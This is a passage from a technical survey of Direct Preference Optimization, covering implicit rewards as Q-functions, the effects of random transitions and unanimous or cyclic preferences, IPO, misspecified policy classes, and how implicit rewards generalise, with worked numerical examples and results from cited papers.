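$$\beta \log \pi^*_\beta(a \mid s) = \big[Q^*(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\big] - V^*(s),$$

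so $\beta$ times the logits equals the bracket, up to a shift that can differ from state to state. Rafailov and colleagues include the reference term in their definition of $Q^*$, which makes the logits themselves the Q-function. With the definition used here, the reference model's logits have to be subtracted first.

| Computed from the optimal model | What it equals |
|---|---|
| $\beta$ × (its logits − reference logits) | $Q^*(s,a)$ plus an unknown shift for each state |
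| $\beta$ × log-ratio of one token | the advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ |
| $\beta$ × sum of log-ratios so far | reward so far $+\, V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_0)$ |
| $\beta$ × sum over the whole response | $r^*(x,y) - V^*(s_0)$ |

The shift matters to anyone who uses the logits to judge how promising a half-written response is. After A in the example, the correct Q-values for C and D are 2 and 0. Logits of 2 and 0 give C a probability of 88% and the state a value of 1.43. Logits of 12 and 10 give C the same probability but the state a value of 11.43. The DPO loss depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't favour the correct pair. The running sum of log-ratios is a safer guide. When the reward comes only at the end, this sum equals the change in value since the prompt.

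Rafailov and colleagues also prove that token rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. A Q-function determines the reward through $r = Q^* - V^*(s_{t+1})$, and a reward determines the Q-function by working backwards from the ends of all possible responses. Their proof relies on the fact that text only grows, so the process never returns to an earlier state. The logits of any language model, well trained or not, are therefore an optimal Q-function for some reward.

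### Models that fall short of the optimum

Xie and colleagues give a version of the identity for policies that are not optimal. Any policy that gives positive probability to the same tokens as the reference can be written as

$$\pi_f(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp\left(\frac{f(s,a) - V_f(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $f$ is an estimate of $Q^*$, and $V_f$ is computed from $f$ just as $V^*$ is from $Q^*$. The estimate may be inconsistent with itself. Its Bellman error at a step,

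$$e_t = f(s_t,a_t) - \big[r(s_t,a_t) + V_f(s_{t+1})\big],$$

is the gap between the estimate for a token and the token's reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Each log-ratio is now $\big(f(s_t,a_t) - V_f(s_t)\big)/\beta$. Replacing $f$ with the bracket plus $e_t$ and adding over the response gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_f(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r^*(x,y) - V_f(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} e_t.$$

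The implicit reward is thus the true reward, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, plus the accumulated Bellman errors, which are zero for $\pi^*_\beta$.

Suppose a model in the two-token example has learned the second step perfectly but still chooses A and B with equal probability. Its $f$ is 0 for both first tokens, although A leads to a state with value 1.43, so the Bellman error at A is −1.43. The implicit rewards of AC, AD and BC are 0.57, −1.43 and 0. The difference between AC and AD is still 2, because both responses contain the same error. The difference between AC and BC is only 0.57, but the true difference is 2.

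Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO implicitly approximates $Q^*$, because fitting the preferences makes these sums of errors nearly equal for responses to the same prompt. In environments with random transitions, estimating squared Bellman errors generally requires two independent samples of what follows the same action. Deterministic transitions remove this need, so the simple DPO loss can be enough. Xie and colleagues also build an exploration method on the identity.

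### Does training credit the right tokens?

The comparisons constrain sums of token scores over whole responses, and many different sets of token scores can have the same sum. If annotators compare only AC with BD, the data determine only the total difference between them, which is 2. One policy that fits chooses A 88% of the time and then picks the second token evenly, so it gives the first token all the credit and rates AD as highly as AC. Another chooses evenly between A and B, follows A with C 88% of the time, and follows B with D only 12% of the time, which gives the second token all the credit. The dataset would need comparisons between responses that share an opening and then diverge to distinguish these policies from the optimal one. Long responses sampled independently usually diverge early, so few pairs isolate a later decision.

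In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues examined the token scores of a Pythia 2.8B model trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and been offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position. When they coloured each token by its log-ratio, the false salary and job title stood out, and the other scores hardly changed. The second error was still visible after the first, which suggests that the model had not simply marked down everything following a mistake. Wrongly inserting "busted knee" and "iPhone" into other summaries gave similar results. These were a few examples with obvious planted errors, and the researchers called for a larger study.

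They also tested a prediction about search. Rearranging the token-level identity shows that, for the optimal policy, the most probable continuation of $K$ tokens is the one that maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\big[r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + V^*(s_K).$$

Searching for probable text with a DPO model should therefore act like searching with a reward model and a value function. Beam search does this by keeping several of the most probable partial responses at each step. In a test on 256 held-out prompts, GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with the dataset's preferred ones. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam, but with more beams the win rate fell and the summaries became extremely long.

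Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline as overoptimisation of the learned reward. The gain at five beams fits the theory, though it does not show that individual tokens have the right scores. As the previous section's example showed, the optimal policy's most probable response is not always the best, so even a perfect search can choose a worse response.

Later work is less favourable to the raw scores. The thesis *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows the token rewards for a pair of responses from UltraFeedback. DPO gave lower scores to several wrong tokens in the rejected response, including a wrong number, but its scores were nearly uniform elsewhere and did not reflect subtler differences between the responses.

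In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) tracked the scores during training. The tokens with the largest scores early in training overlapped only partly with those at the end. The variance of the scores also tended to rise with the reference model's uncertainty about the next token (rank correlation 0.86). Earlier researchers had found that implicit rewards overweight punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this finding to measuring the rewards too early in training.

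Methods that use the scores in training provide some evidence that the scores are useful. Yang and colleagues used a small DPO model to select 30% of the tokens in a dataset, trained larger models only on those tokens, and outperformed methods that used every token. Their loss also differs from DPO's in other ways, so the selection may not explain the whole gain.

Zhao and colleagues weighted each token by a function of its current score and the reference model's uncertainty. With one set of preference labels for Llama-3-8B, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 41.7% to 47.2%, compared with 42.3% for fixed weights, but lowered the model's rating on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.0 to 7.4. With another set of labels, the win rate rose from 40.8% to 50.6% and the MT-Bench rating fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

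*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly, using ProcessBench, which checks whether a model can locate errors in step-by-step mathematical reasoning. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, an implicit reward trained with DPO had an average F1 score of 27.8 out of 100, and one trained on whether each complete answer was correct scored 25.4. Gao and colleagues then kept the log-ratio but trained its average over the tokens so far to predict eventual success from every partial solution. This raised the score to 39.1 without any labels for individual steps.

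When the same models chose the best of several complete answers, their accuracy differed much less, at 25.1% and 26.3% for the first two and 28.1% for the third. This suggests that most of the weakness lies in how the total is divided among steps. Part of the ProcessBench gap may instead come from the benchmark's solutions being written in a different format from the training data. Gao and colleagues object to training the log-ratio only on complete responses and then reading it one step at a time, not to using it to score steps at all.

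### The same start, a proper end and no luck

Each step of the derivation depends on a property of text generation. The two responses must begin from the same state, or $V^*(s_0)$ will not cancel. They must also run to a terminal state, or the value of the last state will remain in the sum.

If annotators in the two-token example saw only the fragments A and B and judged them by the reward earned so far, they would split evenly, because neither fragment has earned any. But the optimal policy's log-ratios for A and B differ by 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% preference for A. Training on the even split would teach the model to treat A and B alike, although only A can lead to the good response.

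The transitions must also be deterministic, meaning that the state and action together determine the next state. Appending a token satisfies this condition. Xie and colleagues show that the prompt can be random and that the learner need not know the transition rule in advance.

If the next state is random, the Bellman equation contains an average, $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1})]$. The values then no longer cancel exactly:

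$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_0) - \sum_t \Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1})]\Big).$$

Each term in the last sum is the luck of one transition, meaning how much better the new state is than the average of the possible next states. The reward collected along the way includes this luck, but a log-ratio doesn't, because it measures the quality of a decision.

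Suppose an agent sends the same request to an unreliable server twice. One request succeeds and earns 1, and the other fails and earns 0. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry on total reward, annotators choose the successful run 73% of the time. But the agent took the same action in the same state both times, so the two runs have identical log-ratios under every policy, and the DPO formula gives 50% however the model is trained. Xie and colleagues therefore consider the unmodified DPO loss unsuitable for random transitions.

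Luck can also lead training to the wrong policy. Suppose a safe action always earns 1, while a risky one earns 3 four times in five and −10 otherwise. The risky action earns less on average, at 0.4, but annotators who judge by results would prefer the risky run about 70% of the time, because a loss of 10 counts as one lost comparison, just as a small loss would. With $\beta = 1$ and an even reference policy, DPO with unlimited data chooses the risky action 70% of the time, whereas the optimal policy does so 35% of the time. Training raises the regret under $J_\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.25. A separate reward model that sees outcomes could learn the rewards 3, −10 and 1, and reinforcement learning would then average over the risky action's outcomes.

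The formula is hard to repair because changing a policy in a general decision process also changes how often it visits each state, as *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) observes. The relation between the optimal policy and the reward is then no longer linear. For this setting, the paper gives a loss that compares how often two policies reach each state-action pair, instead of comparing only their action probabilities.

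### Judging decisions instead of results

The 50% prediction would be correct if annotators ignored luck. This is what the regret-based model of Knox and colleagues implies. It gives the probability of preferring one stretch of behaviour, $\tau_1$, to another, $\tau_2$, as

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\left(\sum_{\tau_1} A^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\tau_2} A^*(s_t,a_t)\right), \qquad A^* = Q^* - V^*.$$

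In one of their examples, an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. It loses two points whether it takes two steps towards the goal or two steps away, so the total reward is the same, though most people would prefer the steps towards the goal. Total reward can also favour a poor decision that turns out well, such as buying a winning lottery ticket.

For deterministic transitions, the regret of a stretch of behaviour is $V^*(s_0) - \big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T)\big]$. If two stretches share a starting state and both finish in terminal states, their regrets differ by as much as their total rewards do. The DPO derivation needs the same conditions. For complete responses to one prompt, the two accounts of annotators therefore make the same predictions and cannot be distinguished using ordinary DPO data.

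*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by total reward. The algorithm then learns an approximation of the advantage and treats it as a reward. This is harmless if the advantage is exact, because it is then the true reward shaped with $\Phi = V^*$. If it is approximate, the best available action in some state may have a nonzero score, and an agent that can return to the same state may then seek or avoid loops.

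In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) turned the regret-based model into a training method. They replace $A^*$ in the preference formula with $\beta \log \pi$, which is the advantage when the objective rewards randomness instead of penalising distance from a reference model. The method extends easily to a reference policy. Because a log-probability is already an advantage, the method needs neither deterministic transitions nor a shared starting state, and stretches of behaviour can stop midway.

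Contrastive preference learning recovers the optimal policy if it has unlimited preferences that follow the regret-based model. With limited data it can favour actions missing from the dataset, as DPO can. Hejna and colleagues counter this by giving less weight to the rejected behaviour. DPO is the special case in which the two stretches of behaviour being compared are single actions taken from the same state.

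They tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, training it on preferences between 64-step segments of behaviour from policies that succeeded about half the time. It outperformed a method with a separate reward model on five of the six tasks when the robot's state was given directly. However, the preference labels were based on a well-trained agent's estimates of regret, so the comparison assumes, as the method does, that annotators judge by regret.

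The method had mixed results in tests on two simulated walking robots, using 100 or 500 human labels. It scored higher than the reward-model baseline on one dataset (109 against 89) and lower on another (48 against 72). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the second dataset followed fixed rules that did not match regret.

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that the optimal advantage is not quite regret, because it assumes that the agent acts optimally after an action, while the policy that produced the data may act poorly. They instead score an action by $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^*(s)$, where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the data. They also prove that $Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$ equals $\beta$ times the expected discounted sum, over later states, of the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the optimal policy. This lets them write the score,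 and hence a loss, entirely in terms of policies.

| Account of annotators | Score of a stretch of behaviour | What the learner must know | Preference for the lucky server request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | $\sum r$ | nothing further | 73% |
| Regret, as in Knox and colleagues | $\sum (Q^* - V^*)$ | nothing further | 50% |
| Policy-labelled regret | $\sum (Q^\pi - V^*)$ | which policy produced each stretch | 50% |

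On the same six robot tasks, each with four kinds of dataset, the method of Cho and colleagues had a higher average success rate than contrastive preference learning in 22 of 24 cases, and in 14 it was the best of the four methods tested. If nobody recorded which policy produced the data, the learner can assume that the policy always takes the observed actions. This worked nearly as well as knowing the policy when all the data came from similar policies, but much less well when the data came from a mixture. In these experiments too, the labels came from estimated regret.

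### Agents in uncertain environments

None of this changes the guarantee for a chatbot writing a single answer, because the model chooses every token after the prompt. An agent that browses the web or talks with a user also receives text it did not choose. Rafailov and colleagues propose using DPO to train such agents on human comparisons of final results. The derivation covers that use only when the environment always responds the same way to the same actions, as a calculator or an unchanging database does. This excludes search results that vary between attempts and users who might have replied differently.

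In those settings, an automatic check of whether a task succeeded labels the result, which depends partly on luck, so it gives DPO the kind of data that led it to the risky action above. If annotators instead judged each decision given what the agent knew, and their preferences followed the regret-based model, they would prefer the risky action only 35% of the time and DPO would reach the optimal policy. Scoring each decision by its average result over many attempts would come closer to these judgments than using a single attempt.

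It remains uncertain whether people can set luck aside in this way. In 2022, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted human preferences better than total reward did, but they collected those preferences in a grid world without random transitions. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, and that training or the design of the labelling interface affects which they judge. The regret-based model also assumes that annotators recognise good decisions, which is less likely in fields they know little about.

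## Which assumptions about preferences and models does the link need?

For complete answers to one prompt, DPO recovers the regularised optimum $\pi^*_\beta$ if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the candidate policies include $\pi^*_\beta$. In practice, annotators may all agree, or their combined preferences may form a cycle, and no network can represent every policy.

### Unanimous preferences

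Under Bradley-Terry, the difference in reward between responses A and B, $\Delta$, grows without limit as annotators approach unanimity in preferring A. If 99.9% of them prefer A, $\Delta$ is 6.9, and if all of them do, no finite value fits. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how this undermines the regularisation. The optimal odds of A against B are the reference odds times $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$. When $\Delta$ is infinite, B has zero probability however large $\beta$ is, so a developer cannot keep the model close to the reference by raising $\beta$.

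This policy is correct under the Bradley-Terry model, where everyone prefers A only if A is infinitely better. But real people can also agree about small differences. Everyone may prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, though hardly anyone would call it much better.

Small samples also produce unanimity by chance. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A and the dataset has three labels for the pair. There is a 51% chance that all three favour A, in which case the best-fitting implicit-reward difference is infinite instead of the true 1.4. With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. The DPO loss on such a pair is 0.0067 at a difference of 5 and 0.000045 at 10, and it keeps falling as the difference grows, without reaching a minimum. The difference stays finite only if training stops early or if changing the model's parameters to increase it would raise the loss on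 other pairs.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three responses and one label for each pair, with labels that ranked the responses consistently. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had learned to always give the top response at every $\beta$ they tried.

A separate reward model fitted exactly to the same labels would also have infinite reward differences. "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that two-stage training is less vulnerable because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit the labels. Reinforcement learning then works with finite rewards, so the KL penalty still has an effect.

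### A squared loss instead of a logistic one

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. Under Bradley-Terry, expected reward is the same, up to a constant, as the average log-odds of winning a comparison against responses from a fixed distribution. On that scale, raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the win probability itself, which cannot exceed one, minus the usual KL penalty. Its loss is

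$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

Each label pulls the difference in implicit reward towards 1/2, and a larger difference raises the loss again. Contradictory labels on the same pair partly cancel. With two responses, an even reference policy and $\beta = 5$, unlimited data give these results:

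| Annotators who prefer A | Implicit-reward difference, DPO | Implicit-reward difference, IPO | Probability of A, DPO | Probability of A, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.499 | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.5 | 1 | 0.525 |

IPO keeps the penalty effective, but its implicit reward no longer estimates $r^*$. A true reward difference of 1 appears as 0.23, and large differences become almost indistinguishable. IPO maximises a regularised win rate rather than $J_\beta$, so a bound on regret under $J_\beta$ does not apply to it without further argument.

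IPO's squared loss leaves other problems unsolved. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that this loss discourages the probability ratio within a pair from moving far from the reference ratio, which the DPO loss on a finite dataset does not do. But Jiang and colleagues object that controlling this ratio does not necessarily keep the whole policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because scaling both probabilities in a pair by the same factor leaves the IPO loss unchanged too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single best policy when the compared responses are the same set as those the reference policy can produce, and they give an example with infinitely many best policies when one response is missing from the comparisons.

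The fixed target can also be too small to reverse a strong preference in the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected response more probability if the reference favoured it by a factor above $\exp(1/(2\beta))$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that factor is about 148, and the probability ratio between two long responses can easily exceed it. The implicit reward still ranks such a pair correctly.

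### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose three annotators rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce these majorities. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note that combining the preferences of annotators with diverse views often produces intransitive preferences like these.

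The fitted reward then depends on which pairs the dataset contains. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives the responses equal rewards and predicts an even split on every pair. If only A–B and B–C appear, the fit predicts that 80% of annotators prefer A to C, although only a third of them do.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage training still have the same optimal policy in this situation, provided that the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimum. But there is no true reward $r^*$, so regret under $J_\beta$ has no definite meaning. One alternative goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, choosing each response a third of the time is one. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) describes earlier work showing that IPO amounts to a search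 for such an equilibrium if the model keeps generating the responses to compare.

### When the policy class is too small

Even if annotators' preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the model may be unable to represent $\pi^*_\beta$. A restricted set of policies allows only a restricted set of implicit rewards, which Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe as a surface in the space of all reward functions. The surface has at most as many dimensions as the model has parameters, whereas the space has one dimension for every prompt-response pair.

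If $r^*$ lies on the surface, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO with unlimited data finds it. Otherwise DPO finds the point on the surface that minimises

$$\sum_{x,\,y_1,\,y_2} n(x,y_1,y_2)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\,\|\,P_r(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\big),$$

where $n$ counts how often each pair appears, $P^*$ gives the true preference probabilities and $P_r$ gives those that the reward $r$ predicts. This is a projection of $r^*$ onto the surface, and the counts act as weights. When no available reward fits every pair, the fit is closest on the pairs that appear most often.

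Gopalan and colleagues prove that the result can be worse than no training, using an example with three responses. In the terms of the earlier example, the poor, fair and good responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy now gives each a probability of one third, and the model has a single parameter $\theta$. Its probabilities are proportional to 1, $e^\theta$ and $e^{-\theta}$, so it can make the fair response more likely only by making the good one less likely. With $\beta = 1$ and unlimited, correctly labelled data, the outcome depends on which pair dominates:

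| Policy | $\theta$ | Probabilities (poor, fair, good) | True reward | $J_\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly fair against poor | 1 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, mostly fair against good | −0.5 | 0.31, 0.19, 0.51 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, mostly good against poor | −2 | 0.12, 0.02, 0.87 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| Best available under $J_\beta$ | −1.0 | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

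In the second row, annotators mostly compared the fair response with the poor one. Matching the true reward difference of 1 between them requires $\theta = 1$, which also puts the implicit reward of the good response 2 below that of the fair one, although it should be 1 above. Training therefore reverses a preference, makes the best response rarer and reduces the average reward below the reference's. Two-stage training with the correct reward could not reduce the average that far, because its second stage maximises $J_\beta$ over the same policies, which include the reference.

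Changing which pairs annotators compare would help, but more labels would not, because the example already assumes unlimited data, exact minimisation of the loss and a reference policy that gives every response a reasonable probability.

### Correcting the projection

The correction proposed by Gopalan and colleagues is based on how two-stage training behaves when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays near the reference. In that case, the reward affects the best policy only through the vector $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, which gives the direction and size of the reward's effect on the parameters. Two rewards that give the same vector lead to the same policy. In the three-response example, the vector depends only on the difference between the rewards of the fair and good responses. Adding 1.5 to both rewards doesn't change the best policy, because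 the model cannot raise both responses' probabilities relative to that of the poor one.

AuxDPO adds a free number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, with the constraint that these numbers exert no net push on $\theta$. The true rewards (0, 1, 2) then split exactly into (0, −0.5, 0.5), which the policy can represent, and (0, 1.5, 1.5), which $\delta$ absorbs. The rewards now fit every pair, so the pair counts no longer matter, and training arrives at $\theta = -0.5$. At $\beta = 1$ this policy scores 1.12, slightly below the best available score of 1.15, because the argument is exact only in the limit of large $\beta$.

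One experiment tested AuxDPO on Llama-3.1-8B using MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects. The base model answered 25.4% correctly. Training on UltraFeedback raised accuracy to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training instead on other MMLU-Pro questions raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

These gains do not show that misspecification was the cause. In the example, one parameter must fit three pairs, but an 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than its dataset has responses, so it can probably fit every training pair without $\delta$. The gradients of different responses are also likely to be linearly independent in such a model, in which case only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the condition on $\delta$ exactly. AuxDPO enforces this condition only approximately, through a penalty, so part of its advantage may come from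 a general regularising effect.

### When DPO and two-stage training coincide

Two-stage training needs a reward class that contains $r^*$, whereas DPO needs a policy class that contains $\pi^*_\beta$. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods under $J_\beta$ with unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| Reward class contains $r^*$? | Policy class contains $\pi^*_\beta$? | Result |
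|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both methods reach $\pi^*_\beta$ |
| yes | no | two-stage training finds the best available policy, and DPO may do worse |
| no | yes | DPO reaches $\pi^*_\beta$, and two-stage training may do worse |
| no | no, but both classes express the same rewards | both methods perform equally well |
| no | no, and one class is more expressive | either method may win |

Collecting new comparisons from the model during training does not always fix DPO when only the policy class is too small. When the policy and reward classes are too small in the same way, collecting them can produce a better policy than either offline DPO or two-stage training. The pairs in the dataset then depend on what the model currently writes, which changes the weights in the projection.

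Developers often use a smaller network for the reward model than for the policy, so the reward class can be too small. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Shi and colleagues still consider an inadequate policy class the more common problem, because a policy has to represent both the reward and the value of what may follow each token.

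Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF are equivalent when the policy and reward classes express the same rewards, regardless of the amount or coverage of data. Both methods maximise the same likelihood over the same set of reward functions, so the best-fitting reward model equals DPO's implicit reward. The DPO policy is already optimal for that reward, so the reinforcement-learning stage cannot improve it. With a reference policy, their proof also assumes that the policy class contains the minimiser of the DPO loss over all policies.

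### Why the methods differ in practice

Swamy and colleagues then designed an experiment that closely matched these conditions. They used Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and trained the policy and the reward model from the same starting network on the same human labels. To avoid comparing different algorithms, they used the DPO loss in both offline and online training. In online training, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed a new training pair.

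The theory predicts no difference, but the online procedure won. Its lead in win rate over offline DPO stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of human data. The new pairs contained no new human judgements, since the reward model had learned from the labels that offline DPO also used. Several common explanations did not fit the results:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
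|---|---|---|
| Online training keeps the policy closer to the reference | use the same penalty in both procedures | the gap remained |
| Extra pairs make optimisation easier | nearly triple the number of prompts | almost no further gain |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | use only responses from the supervised fine-tuned model | an online round still improved the DPO model |

One hypothesis is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that networks learn simple functions from less data. In two-stage RLHF, a reward model first finds a simple rule that fits the preferences. The second stage then considers only policies that are optimal for simple rules, while DPO has to search among all policies.

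If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the summaries had only two words, and the online round improved the win rate by about one point at most. In another, the reward measured word overlap with a human-written summary, so judging accurately would require the text of that summary, and the online round brought no gain. Both results fit the prediction, but two-word summaries also give a policy fewer ways to depart from its data, so the first test does not isolate the effect of judging difficulty.

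Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the explanation is provably correct. A policy generates two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. The optimal policy's score for that token also includes the value of the second token, which can depend on all $d$ features. Ignoring constants, a reward model needs about $k\log d$ comparisons and DPO needs about $d$. With $k = 5$ and $d = 1{,}000$, that is about 35 comparisons for the reward model and 1,000 for DPO. They also trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons about the quality or safety of answers, and the explicitly learned reward was more accurate than the implicit reward when data were scarce.

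### How implicit rewards generalise

Lin and colleagues (2024) also used Gemma-2B to test changes in prompts and responses separately, because both had changed together in their tests on other datasets. In one test, they changed the prompts from Reddit posts to news articles. In the other, they took prompts from the same source but used responses written by a different model. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests.

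Their comparison left the cause open, because an implicit reward differs from an explicit one in two ways. It is a sum of token scores, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Swamy and colleagues tested an intermediate version that sums the policy's log-probabilities without the reference term. It was less accurate than the explicit reward on held-out summaries, and adding the reference term lowered accuracy further. The three reward models ranked in the same order when used to select the best of many summaries.

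Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit reward's dependence on particular tokens to how probabilities change during training. An explicit reward model scores a representation of the answer. If that representation captures meaning, raising the score of one answer also raises the scores of answers that mean the same. An implicit reward is computed from token probabilities, which must sum to one at each position, so making "yes" more likely as the first word of an answer leaves less probability for "certainly".

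When responses are one token long and training changes only the network's final layer, the implicit reward provably ranks pairs of tokens absent from the training data with exactly 50% accuracy, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank these pairs correctly if its representations separate good responses from bad ones.

Another experiment used ordinary sentences. The prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement, and the researchers wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement, using four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three random seeds. On new prompts with the original responses, both kinds of reward model always preferred the correct response. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models were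 right only 1.9% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

This result also applies to the trained policies. Training a model to agree in one set of words lowered its odds of agreeing in another set below those of the reference model. The experiment used only eight responses, and a varied dataset should reduce the effect. In their larger tests on UltraFeedback, with six models of up to 8 billion parameters, the implicit reward was still consistently less accurate than the explicit one on held-out pairs. Lin and colleagues had found no clear difference on such pairs.

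Razin and colleagues also prove in general what their Hamiltonian-cycle test suggested, that a model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them. An implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $m$ while the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most $\exp(m/\beta)$. If that probability starts at one in a billion, the model can achieve a margin of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$ with the probability no higher than about one in 45,000. The proof is compatible with a narrower form of Swamy and colleagues' explanation, in which a policy's token scores take more data to learn than a reward, as in the two-token case.

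### The case for abandoning implicit rewards

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explicit Preference Optimization* for giving up the implicit reward. They define the ideal policy as one that gives responses in proportion to human preferences, and consider a reference policy that is ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Under mild assumptions about the data, they prove that if training with DPO, IPO or a similar loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must make the policy worse on those where the reference is ideal. These losses all apply the same regularisation to every prompt, and their minimum almost never lies at the reference policy.

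Suppose 73% of annotators prefer A to B and the reference policy already gives A 73% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, DPO raises this rate to 88%. A larger $\beta$ reduces the change on this prompt but also limits improvement on others. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the DPO policy approaches one that always gives A, so no value of $\beta$ gives the ideal policy on every prompt. Hu and colleagues propose losses, called EXPO, that avoid both problems, and they report higher win rates than DPO-based methods on real preference data.

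Two-stage training with a perfect reward model would also raise the probability of A from 73% to 88%, because the policy with that probability maximises $J_\beta$. The objection is therefore to the regularised objective, and replacing the implicit reward with an explicit one would not answer it. Whether 88% is worse than 73% depends on the developer's purpose. A developer who wants answers to reflect the range of human opinion may prefer 73%, while one who wants each user to receive the answer most people like would want A even more often than 88% of the time.

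The evidence from paraphrases is a stronger reason not to score new text with an implicit reward. A developer can instead train a separate reward model to label new responses and keep the DPO loss for the policy. Dropping the implicit reward from the loss as well would give up the exact link between policy and reward that regret proofs for DPO rely on.

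## How does an error in the implicit reward become regret?

With finite data, the implicit reward $\hat r$ of a trained policy $\hat\pi$ will be wrong for some responses, with error $e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$. In the token-level account, this error is the sum of the response's Bellman errors, up to a constant for each prompt. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, bound the regret that such errors cause. They express regret in terms of the errors on two policies' responses, use maximum likelihood to bound the errors on the data, and use a coverage coefficient to extend that bound to the policies' responses.

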